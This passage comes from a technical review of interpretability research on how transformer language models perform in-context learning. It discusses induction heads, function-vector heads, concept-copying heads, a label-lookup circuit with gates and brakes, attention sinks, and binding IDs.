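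Once $\gamma$ is in place, attending to the right label improves the answer. The untrained first layer has written an average of the preceding tokens onto each position. An item has more weight in the average at its own label than at any other label, because earlier labels come before the item and later ones average over more tokens. But that weight is small, and the gradient on $\beta$ is only of order $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ has grown, $\alpha$ follows quickly because a clearer record of the item now improves the answer directly. The whole head therefore takes time proportional to $N^2$ to form, so in long contexts, doubling the number of pairs makes it take about four times as long.

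This seems to contradict the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, in which induction heads form after fewer updates when contexts are longer. They discuss a similar conflict with an earlier study of associative recall and suggest that context length has several effects. Longer contexts make the right match harder to find, but in ordinary training they also supply more tokens per update and more repeated pairs. The proof by Muşat and colleagues leaves out both benefits because it assumes that each update uses the entire data distribution and that each sequence contains exactly one useful repetition. Their result isolates the difficulty of searching a longer context and doesn't predict when induction heads form in real pretraining.

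Their proofs also assume that all weights start at zero. The result about time further assumes that all item, label and position vectors are perpendicular to one another, that the question always concerns the last pair, and that only the three numbers can change.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to attention-only models with any number of layers and heads. It covers tasks in which the next token depends on a list of short blocks of tokens, which can be any distance apart. In associative recall, each block has two tokens. The class also includes matching on several preceding tokens, the task with John and Mary, and following a chain of pairs, where the value found in one pair becomes the key for the next.

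For all these tasks, Musat and colleagues describe the weights as combinations of a few elementary operations, such as "find the same token" and "go back one position", applied to the outputs of earlier heads. They prove that if a model's weights start as such a combination, training keeps them that way. They don't prove that arbitrary initial weights move towards this form, although the weights in their experiments did. When several circuits could solve a task, the initial weights determined which one developed, and a small change in those weights could lead to a different circuit. This is one reason two models trained on the same relational task might solve it differently.

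### The challenge from function-vector heads

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, rather than a lower loss on later tokens. In few-shot learning, the prompt shows several solved examples of a task and the model must solve a new one. For example, after "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", it should answer "small". Literal copying doesn't help because "small" isn't in the prompt.

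A function-vector head is an attention head whose output carries a compact description of the task that the examples show, such as "give the opposite". Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 45 language tasks. They identified function-vector heads with a method from Todd and colleagues:

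1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, each with ten examples, and record the head's average output $\bar a$.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "short" and the prompt no longer shows the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, but replace the head's output $a$ with $\bar a$.

The head's score is the resulting improvement on the right answer $y$:

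$$S = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for $y$. A head gets a high score if its usual output for the task can make up for examples that no longer show it. In most of the models, adding the combined output of the top heads to a shuffled prompt restored most of the accuracy, although this failed in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

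Yin and Steinhardt then took the top 2% of heads on each score, about 20 of the 1,024 heads in their largest models. In seven models no head belonged to both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score.

This relation can make ablation results misleading. Removing the top 10% or 20% of heads by induction score also removes many function-vector heads, so researchers may wrongly attribute the damage to the loss of induction. In Yin and Steinhardt's first round of ablations, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. It hurt less than removing function-vector heads, but the difference narrowed as they removed more heads.

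In the second round, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it greatly. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model they were about equal. This may help explain why earlier work on small models attributed more in-context learning to induction heads.

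The ranking was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the gap in loss between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gap more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference was smaller in larger models.

The second round shows that a large model can do without most of its induction heads on few-shot tasks, as long as its main function-vector heads are intact. Matching and copying may still play a part, because any head that ranks near the top on both scores remains in place when the other induction heads are removed. The reported accuracy is also an average over 19 tasks, so we can't tell from it whether the four tasks that involve pairings in the prompt, like the pairing of Ann and pie, depend more on induction heads than the rest.

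### From one type of head to the other

Induction heads may still matter for how few-shot learning develops. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads, before strong function-vector heads formed, and kept rising until the end of training. In Olsson and colleagues' models, by contrast, the gap in loss between early and late tokens stopped growing after the phase change.

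Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early, along with those of the other induction heads, then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction is a stepping stone, a simple mechanism that heads learn first and some later replace with one that works better on few-shot tasks.

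Alternatively, these heads may keep performing induction but combine it with other functions, which would also lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. The stepping-stone account is also incomplete, since some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing it directly by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

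### A model with a built-in copying head

If large models can do few-shot tasks without most of their induction heads, those heads may mainly serve literal copying. Even for copying, though, the number of heads is a poor guide to ability, as a model with a different output layer shows. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a copying head next to the layer that normally produces the next-token probabilities. Like an attention head, it compares a query with a key at every earlier position. But it doesn't write a vector into the residual stream. It turns its attention weights directly into probabilities for the tokens at those positions, and the model mixes the two predictions:

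$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{vocab}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

The model computes a new $\lambda$ for each token. For example, if the text ends in "Ann loves", the ordinary output might give "pie" a probability of 0.1, while the copying head puts 0.9 of its attention on an earlier "pie". If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the final probability of "pie" is $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.74$. When the context contains nothing suitable to copy, the copying head can attend to a special "sink" entry, which lowers $\lambda$ and gives the ordinary output more weight.

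Godey and Artzi trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without this copying head and tested them on random token sequences that repeat once. At a total length of 128 tokens, they counted 13 to 15 induction heads in the ordinary models and 4 in those with a copying head. Yet with full attention, the model with the copying head predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary model got worse as the distance grew. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model's loss was 13.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 nats it would have got by giving every token the same probability.

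The count includes only the standard attention heads. The copying head does the last step of induction, so the model still uses induction. To find "pie" after "Ann loves", the copying head needs a key at "pie" that reflects the words before it, and earlier layers must still supply this information.

Godey and Artzi attribute the better performance mostly to the copying head's effect on training. The ordinary output layer passes only a small part of the error signal back to the rest of the network, and the copying head gives that signal a second route. When they blocked this route but kept the head, most of the improvement disappeared.

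### How the measure changes the answer

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison of the two measures. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The "grown" model started with 4 layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them during training. The "looped" model had 28 layers but ran 8 of them twice.

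Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations by Yin and Steinhardt, again sparing the top heads of the other type. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads shrank the gap between early and late tokens more. But when they removed a larger share of induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, copying layers had also copied induction heads, and 10 of its 12 strongest induction heads came from two that were already strong in the original four layers. How much a model depends on induction heads can therefore vary with its architecture and training method, even among models of the same size trained on the same data.

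They also measured the damage at each position in the text after removing 9% of heads. Removing function-vector heads caused damage that levelled off after the first part of the text, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting later tokens in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary model.

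That last result can be compatible with the other measure, even though removing induction heads reduced the gap between early and late tokens more in the ordinary model too, because the gap is a difference between two losses. If an ablation raises the loss by 0.5 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the gap stays the same. If it raises the loss by 0.1 at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the gap shrinks by 0.2, even though the ablation harms the model's predictions less. The measure therefore picks up heads whose contribution grows with the length of the context and misses heads that help equally at every position. For the same reason, a model with a larger gap isn't necessarily better. The looped model's loss fell more over the course of a text than the ordinary model's, but it was still higher at the end.

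If in-context learning means that later tokens become easier to predict, induction heads explain almost all of it in small attention-only models. They also contribute to this improvement in larger models, but no ablation has shown that they account for most of it. If in-context learning means solving a new task from examples, function-vector heads matter more than induction heads in most of the models tested.

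A relational query like "Who loves pie?" fits neither definition of in-context learning well. The model has to retrieve a pairing that the prompt states only once, with no solved examples and no long text over which small gains could add up. Literal induction would not be enough either, because it would predict the full stop that followed the earlier "pie", not "Ann".

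## How does a model match on meaning or class instead of identical tokens?

An induction head needs the same token to occur twice, but many queries don't repeat anything exactly. A prompt may state that Ann loves pie and then ask who is fond of pastry, or list French words and ask for their English translations. A model can loosen match-and-copy by copying a word's meaning instead of its tokens, or by searching for an earlier item of the same class instead of the same token. Researchers have found attention heads of both kinds.

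### Copying the meaning of a word

A model may split "waxwing" into three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time can repeat such a word but can't translate it, because the translation may have a different number of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, propose that models copy text by two routes. Token induction heads, the induction heads of the previous sections, copy text verbatim, while concept induction heads copy whole words by meaning.

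To find the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that help to predict a token before the model has reached it. Each prompt had a run of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and the word's first token, "w". In a corrupted version, other random tokens replaced the whole first half, so there was no "waxwing" to copy. They then ran the corrupted prompt but took one head's output, at the position just before the final "w", from the original run. If this raised the probability of "ax", the head had probably carried more than the next token. The concept copying score averages this effect over a set $C$ of 1,024 names and other terms:

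$$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\Big[P(c_2\mid \text{patched})-P(c_2\mid \text{corrupted})\Big]$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of the term. For token heads, they put random tokens in place of the word and measured the effect on the very next token.

Few heads scored highly on both measures in the four models tested, which had about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The two types also attended to different positions. When Llama-2-7b was about to repeat "windowpane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane", the last piece of the word. Because of the causal mask, that last piece is the first position that can hold the meaning of the complete word.

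Single heads had small effects. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next best head. Ablating many heads at once gives stronger evidence. The prompts for the ablation test listed ten words in one language and nine English translations, and the model had to supply the tenth translation. Other versions required synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, including copies of nonsense tokens.

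In Llama-2-7b, removing the top concept heads hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms but not verbatim copying. Removing the top token heads made the model fail at copying nonsense, but it could still translate. The model could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because either set of heads is enough for them. But the list items are numbered, so a head could find the right item by matching the "10" in the second list to the identical "10" in the first. The test therefore mainly concerns what the heads copy.

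Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated word for word. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression, but the other models' rewritten code was wrong. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 because it produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether, so these examples don't measure how often paraphrasing happens.

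The separation was weaker for single-token words and mostly absent in Pythia-6.9b, where removing token heads also damaged translation. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they note that Pythia was trained on much less text than the other models, so its two routes may not have separated fully.

The concept heads' outputs do not seem to depend on a particular language. Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". Other heads, called function-vector heads, carry a description of the task. Patching their outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one changed the output language to English but kept the word's meaning, though the same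 method failed to switch Chinese output to Italian.

A follow-up on Llama-2-7b, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* by Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), looked for the same division in the weights. They summed the products of the output and value matrices of the top 80 concept heads and applied the resulting matrix to the model's vectors for single words. If the matrix extracts meaning, Athens − Greece + China should land nearest to Beijing. Accuracy on such analogies was 80%, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. The matrix from the token heads worked better on analogies between word forms, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

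### Finding a label by class

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a November preprint, Gao and Gao (2026) trace how a model performs a task in which the search itself depends on meaning. The prompt pairs sentences with invented labels. "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" is followed by an arrow and "bar", and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" by an arrow and "foo". After up to twelve such examples, the prompt ends with a new sentence, "I would not go back to that place", and an arrow. The answer is "bar", but nothing in training could have taught the model that "bar" stands for a complaint. Literal induction doesn't help, because both labels have followed an arrow equally often.

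Gao and Gao studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In their account, the answer to this prompt comes about in four steps:

1. At each label token, about twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers attend back to the preceding sentence and add its class to the residual stream. The position of the first "bar" then holds both the label and a record that it followed a complaint.
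2. At the final arrow, other heads compute the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers use this class as their query. They match it against the records at the label tokens and copy the labels from the positions that fit.
4. The last layers turn the copied labels into a higher logit for "bar".

This is the induction circuit with a class in place of the previous token. The writers play the role of the previous-token head, and the readers use what the writers stored as a key, which is key composition. The two vectors being matched don't have to be similar. In Qwen, the vector for the new sentence's class is almost perpendicular to the one the writers store (cosine 0.07), but the readers' learned query and key matrices still give the pair a high score.

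*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* had already described models as encoding each text and then merging it with its label. Gao and Gao identify the heads that do this and describe how later heads use the result.

The lookup works only for classes that the model already represents. The models never learned labels based on categories such as parity or the third letter of a word, however many examples they had. When Gao and Gao added a class signal by hand at both the label tokens and the query, accuracy on parity rose from 50% to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could evidently already use such a signal. Adding it at only one of the two places had almost no effect.

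### Two swaps that separate the key from the value

According to this account, a label token gives the readers the class of the preceding sentence as a key and, separately, the label itself as a value. Gao and Gao tested this by changing one at a time and measuring the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2 nats, the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the other.

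In the first experiment, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt and left the sentences unchanged. This reverses the correct answer, and the margin for the original answer fell by 7.18 nats in Qwen, 5.55 in SmolLM3 and 4.92 in Llama. In the second experiment, they kept the labels but replaced one example's sentence with a sentence from the other class, so that "foo" might now follow a complaint. This lowered the margin in Qwen by 2.87 nats, which cuts the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18.

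For each change, they took either the keys or the values at the label tokens in the altered prompt and patched them into the original run. The table shows the results for Qwen's eight most selective readers. Negative numbers mean a shift away from the original answer.

| Change to the prompt | Whole effect (nats) | Readers' values only | Readers' keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels | −7.18 | −2.16 | +0.56 |
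| Replace one sentence, other class | −2.87 | +0.10 | −0.55 |
| Replace one sentence, same class | +0.08 | within ±0.06 | within ±0.06 |

Exchanging the labels works through the values, and changing a sentence's class works through the keys. In the control (last row), replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length had almost no effect, so the second experiment measures the effect of class rather than wording.

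The eight readers account for only part of each effect. For the label exchange, patching the values in all heads of layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect, while patching random sets of heads of the same size moved the margin by at most 0.03 nats. For the changed sentence, patching those layers accounted for 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. In one place the preprint attributes this figure to the keys, and in another to the keys and values together, so the comparison in the table is clearer evidence.

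Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the label exchange exactly, but this isn't evidence about what the model learned. Gao and Gao prove that it would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at those tokens, so after the patch every other position receives the same inputs as in the altered prompt.

The effect of the swaps also varied more across models than the table suggests. In Llama, changing one sentence moved the margin by only 0.23 nats. The effect again ran through the label tokens in the middle layers, but it was much smaller.

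### Why attention needs a default target

Sometimes none of the labels is worth copying, but a head must still put its weight somewhere because softmax weights always sum to one. Lowering all the scores equally doesn't help, since three positions with equal scores each get a third of the weight whether those scores are 0 or −10. Many heads therefore put their unused weight on one early position, usually the first, largely regardless of what it contains. This position is called an attention sink. The induction heads that attend to the start token when they find no match are an example.

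*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model needs an attention sink to do one simple task. Each sequence begins with a start token and contains one trigger token at some position $j$. The model must output the average of the tokens from position 2 to $j$ at the trigger, and zero everywhere else. If a model with one attention layer does this with a small enough error, its attention weight on the start token at every non-trigger position is almost certain to be close to 1.

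The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a non-trigger position gives a fixed share $\gamma$ of its attention weight to an ordinary token $x$. The output there has to be zero up to an error $\eta$, so the vector the head copies from $x$ can be no larger than about $\eta/\gamma$. (Ran-Milo uses short sequences to rule out cancellation between several such vectors.) The same must hold for many different tokens, so the head maps them all to nearly zero. But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it has to average these tokens. Two sequences with different tokens would then give nearly the same output although their averages differ.

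With several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in at least one layer and at one non-trigger position. Replacing softmax with the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero, removes the need for a sink because all of a head's weights can be zero at once. Ran-Milo showed that this version can solve the task exactly without a sink, and small trained models also solved it without one.

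The theorem concerns attention-only models and one artificial task, but Ran-Milo cites similar heads in real models. One in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. Another, in Llama 2-7B, is active on code and attends to the first position on ordinary prose.

### The gate

The readers in Gao and Gao's circuit have a sink too. Suppose a prompt contains $N$ labels, of which $n$ belong to the right class. If matching labels score $L$, other labels score 0 and the sink scores $S$, a reader's total weight on the matching labels is

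$$m=\frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L}+(N-n)+r+e^{S}}$$

where $r$ is the contribution of all other positions. Take four labels, two of them matching, with $L=2$ and $r=0$. If the sink scores 5, it gets 90% of the weight and the matching labels get 9%. If its score drops to 2, the matching labels get 61%. A signal that changes only the sink's score can therefore turn the lookup on or off.

Gao and Gao found such a signal, which they call the gate, that depends on whether any label has appeared more than once. They compared pairs of prompts with the same four example sentences. One prompt in each pair used two labels twice each, and the other used four different labels. When no label repeated, Qwen answered with one of the labels on only 10% of prompts, and one of its strongest readers put 91% of its attention on the sink.

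The signal starts with sixteen duplicate-token heads in layers 1 to 9, which attend from a label to earlier copies of it. Later heads collect this information at the final arrow, where a single direction in the residual stream represents it. The projection onto this direction was about +18 with repeated labels and −21 without. Removing the sixteen heads lowered it to about zero, only about halfway to −21, while removing sixteen random heads barely changed it. The model must therefore have another source of the signal, which Gao and Gao haven't identified.

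Adding the gate direction to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by between 1.75 and 3.65 nats in three readers. A random direction of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats. The gap between matching and other labels grew by less than 0.5 nats, so the gate mainly affects whether the readers attend to labels, and has less effect on which labels they attend to.

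The link from the gate to the answer is less complete, since only about a quarter to a third of the gate's effect passes through the route Gao and Gao describe. With the duplicate-token heads removed, adding the gate direction raised the margin by 0.58 nats. The margin still rose by 0.43 nats when they kept that direction out of the queries of the top twenty readers. At double strength, the increases were 0.90 and 0.61 nats.

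Experiments with a 3.4-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch suggest why a gate might develop. The model learned to look up labels without a gate when the lookup always gave the right answer. In another version of the training data, the answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five models learned this version, and all four developed a signal for repetition. Steering with this signal worked only partly, and the results varied between models.

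### The brakes

A further 24 heads in Qwen, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of whichever label came last in the prompt. Removing them raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. But the readers score the last label 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher than the first, and without the brakes the model preferred the most recent label. The average margin doesn't show this preference because the last label is right in some prompts and wrong in others.

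Llama has a similar set of heads, although no single one stands out. Removing its 24 strongest candidates together raised the margin by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for removing random heads.

Further training on prompts with many examples left the brakes unchanged and made the readers about three times as important. Gao and Gao had expected it to strengthen the brakes, since a preference for the last label hurts performance on such prompts. How the brakes develop is still unknown.

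### How much of the answer the circuit explains

No single reader head matters much. Removing the most important one in Qwen made the result 0.09 nats worse, while removing twenty together made it 0.74 nats worse. Removing twenty random heads had no real effect. Gao and Gao suggest this is because no head contributes more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

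That explains why one head isn't enough, but not why there are about ninety. The readers must carry different information, because a few amplified ones couldn't replace the rest. When Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty readers, the loss on prompts with rare words as labels rose by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced that increase only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made matters worse.

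To measure how much of the class's effect passes through the readers, they changed the class of one example's sentence and patched only the twenty readers' outputs at the final arrow. In Qwen, this reproduced 1.08 of the class flip's 1.80-nat effect, or 60 percent. It reproduced about half the effect in Llama and slightly more than all of it in SmolLM3, where other components must work in the opposite direction. In Qwen and SmolLM3, later heads and MLPs relay much of the readers' output, whereas Llama's readers appear to affect the logits without this relay.

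Gao and Gao also tested whether the named heads are sufficient. At the final arrow, they replaced each remaining head's output with its average or with its output from a similar prompt. In Qwen, keeping 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin. Keeping 189, about a sixth of the model's total, made the margin larger than in the intact model, because many of the replaced heads reduce it. The model processed the rest of the prompt normally in these tests, so they show that the named heads can read the stored labels but not that they can store them.

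The smaller test also shows how much such results depend on the replacement values. An early version took these values from prompts with a different pair of labels. After Gao and Gao corrected this, one result for the 79 heads changed from 0.49 nats above the intact model to 0.28 nats below it.

The evidence comes from tasks with two classes, short sentences and at most twelve examples. Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a working gate in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the same heads still did the lookup in an instruction-tuned version. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have replicated the circuit. The examples may also interact more than this account implies. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of Gemma-2 2B, describes a circuit in which information passes between examples before the model combines them, perhaps more so when the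 examples are ambiguous.

When the labels were words with their own meaning, such as "animal" and "food", nearly half of the margin depended on that meaning rather than on how the examples used the words. This part came mostly from outside the circuit.

The lookup also relies on the small number of classes. It doesn't matter which "bar" after a complaint the model copies from, and the repeated labels open the gate. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", by contrast, the possible answers are names that occur once each. Both clauses describe the same kind of fact, so a class such as "person who loves a food" fits Pete as well as Ann. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model needs a record that distinguishes the pair Ann and pie from the pair Pete and jam.

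## How does a model keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity?

A model can link each entity to its attribute, which researchers call binding, by giving both the same internal tag. In "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the entity Pete and the attribute jam could carry one tag, and Ann and pie another. The causal mask prevents the vector at "Ann" from including information from "pie", which comes later, but that vector can still record that Ann is the second person in the text.

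### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that language models link entities to their attributes using abstract tags called binding IDs. In their main task, the prompt says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city one of them lives in. On their account, the vectors at "Alice" and "France" each hold the word's content plus a shared ID, and the vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand" share a different one. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the attribute with Bob's ID, "Thailand", and outputs "Bangkok".

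If a vector holds only its own word and an ID, it should work equally well in another prompt. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability. Suppose a second prompt begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. They would replace the vectors at "France" in every layer with those at "Italy" and keep the other context vectors fixed. LLaMA-30B, the model they used most, then answers as though Alice lived in Rome. "Italy" was the first country in its own prompt, so its ID matches Alice's. If its vectors had encoded Carol as the resident, they would not have helped the model answer a question about Alice.

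The second prediction, position independence, is that the model finds an attribute by its ID, regardless of where the attribute appears in the text. LLaMA applies position information in every layer, when attention compares queries with keys, so researchers can change a vector's apparent position without changing its content. Shifting the two people's positions until they had swapped barely changed the answers. Shifting the countries' positions slightly favoured the later country, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias and correct for it when they calculate accuracy.

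They also changed the IDs directly. For this they assumed that the model simply adds an ID vector to the vector for the word:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

Here $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ is the vector at entity $e$ in pair $k$, $f_E(e)$ is the part that depends on the word, and $b_E(k)$ is the ID. The second equation splits the attribute vectors in the same way. Averaging over 500 prompts makes the word-dependent part about the same for both countries, so subtracting the first country's average vector from the second's leaves the difference between their IDs. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap the two IDs.

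After the exchange, the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and accuracy on the original answers fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the people's IDs had the same effect. When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged both, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

The IDs also carried over between tasks. In prompts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%), and then added ID differences from other tasks. Differences from a task about coloured shapes brought accuracy to 71%. Differences from sentences that list all the people and then all the countries, with "respectively" at the end, brought it to 87%, almost the same as the original task's own differences (88%). The IDs therefore do more than mark which words share a clause.

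New vectors made by mixing IDs also worked as IDs, but the model confused the two pairs if their vectors were too close together. So the IDs are more like positions in a continuous space than separate labels, which matters once a prompt contains many pairs.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) similarly swaps IDs in models trained from scratch.

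Feng and Steinhardt also report an exception in a multiple-choice task. The prompt listed two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review, and the model had to answer with a letter. They replaced the vectors at the end of each option word and the space after it with those from a prompt in which the letters were exchanged. If the model relied on IDs, this should change nothing, because "Negative" is the first option in both prompts and would have the same ID. Instead, it reversed nearly all the answers. They conclude that the instruction-tuned model, Tulu-13B, had stored the letter directly with the option, which they call direct binding.

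### Order of appearance as the tag

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that the abstract ID, which could stand for anything that differs between pairs, mainly records their order. Their prompts put seven objects into seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and so on) and end with "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's letter in this last sentence and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the vectors varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the vectors lined up along one direction according to when each box had first appeared. They call this information an ordering ID.

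They then pushed the vector at "Z" along that direction in equal steps. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two changed it to "map". A step did not always move the answer by one place, because a third gave "map" again and a fourth gave "string", skipping the coat in between. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can end within the same range or jump over the next one.

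The direction might have encoded a token's position in the text rather than the order of the boxes, since both increase from box to box. Putting filler of varying length, such as "I see that", before the list separated the two, because it moved every box to a later position without changing the order. The values along the direction still correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with filler length.

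Another control suggests that matching ordering IDs do not by themselves show that the model has bound an object to a box. Dai and colleagues rewrote the sentences to mention the same objects and boxes without saying that any object was in any box. The ordering IDs of objects and boxes still matched almost as well as before, so the model evidently assigns these IDs by order of appearance, whether or not a sentence links the items.

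Matching each person to the food with the same number would fail on a text such as "Ann and Pete came to lunch. Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", because Ann is the first person but pie is the second food. The model needs to store the person's number with the food. Dai and colleagues examined only the vectors in the query, so their experiments don't show what the model stores at the items.

### Lookbacks in a story about two characters

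Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced both the storing and the retrieval. They describe a recurring operation, the lookback, in which a model copies one piece of information to two places so that attention can later connect them. It has three parts:

- The address is the copy at the earlier token and serves as the key.
- The payload is the information stored beside the address, which attention copies as the value.
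- The pointer is the copy at the later token and serves as the query.

In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the answer comes about as follows:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at "Bob" and "bottle" hold their ordering IDs, first character and first object. Carla and the cup are second.
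2. In layers 33 to 38, the position of "beer" holds copies of the IDs of Bob and the bottle, which form an address. Its payload is the drink's own ordering ID, first drink.
3. By layer 34, the IDs of Bob and the bottle have also reached the last token of the prompt through the question. They form a pointer that matches the address at "beer" and brings back "first drink".
4. In layers 34 to 52, the last token holds "first drink", which is now the pointer for a second lookback. Between layers 52 and 56, it matches the same ordering ID at "beer" and brings back the word itself.

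The model therefore retrieves a number first and then a word. To confirm this, Prakash and colleagues asked about Carla's cup in a story where the right answer was "coffee". They then replaced the vector at the last token with the one from an altered story, which used different drinks and had Carla act first, filling the cup with tea. When they patched after layer 56, the output was "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, as expected if the vector held the answer. But between layers 34 and 52, the output was "beer", the first drink in the original story. Beer doesn't appear in the altered story, so the patched vector must have carried something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original.

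They tested the address and payload by exchanging the vectors at the two drinks, using a version of the story with its two sentences in reverse order. Doing this in layers 33 to 38 switched the answer to the other drink in the original story. In another test, they changed the ordering IDs at the characters and objects but froze the vectors at the drinks, so that the pointer changed and the address did not. This also switched the answer. Without the freeze, the pointer and address would change together and still match.

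A question about what Bob believes his own bottle contains has the same answer as a question about what is in the bottle, so it doesn't really test belief. Other stories add a sentence saying whether one character can observe the other. When asked what Bob believes Carla's cup contains, the model should answer "coffee" if he can see her and "unknown" if he can't. Prakash and colleagues took vectors from a story in which he can see her and patched them into one in which he can't. Patching only the sentence about visibility worked up to layer 23, and patching only the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In the layers between, they had to patch both, which is expected if a pointer and an address have to match. It is less certain what this lookback retrieves, although early evidence suggests it is the ordering ID of the observed character.

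These results come from short stories with two characters, and only from stories where the model answered correctly. A pointer in such a story only has to distinguish first from second.

### Position, name or direct pointer

Longer lists show that order isn't enough. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, which is also the source of the example about Ann and pie, distinguish three ways in which a model could find an answer:

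- The positional mechanism uses the place of the group in the list. It looks for the answer in, say, the second group.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. If the question is about Ann, it looks for the group that contains "Ann".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. The pointer starts at the answer's own token and leads back to it.

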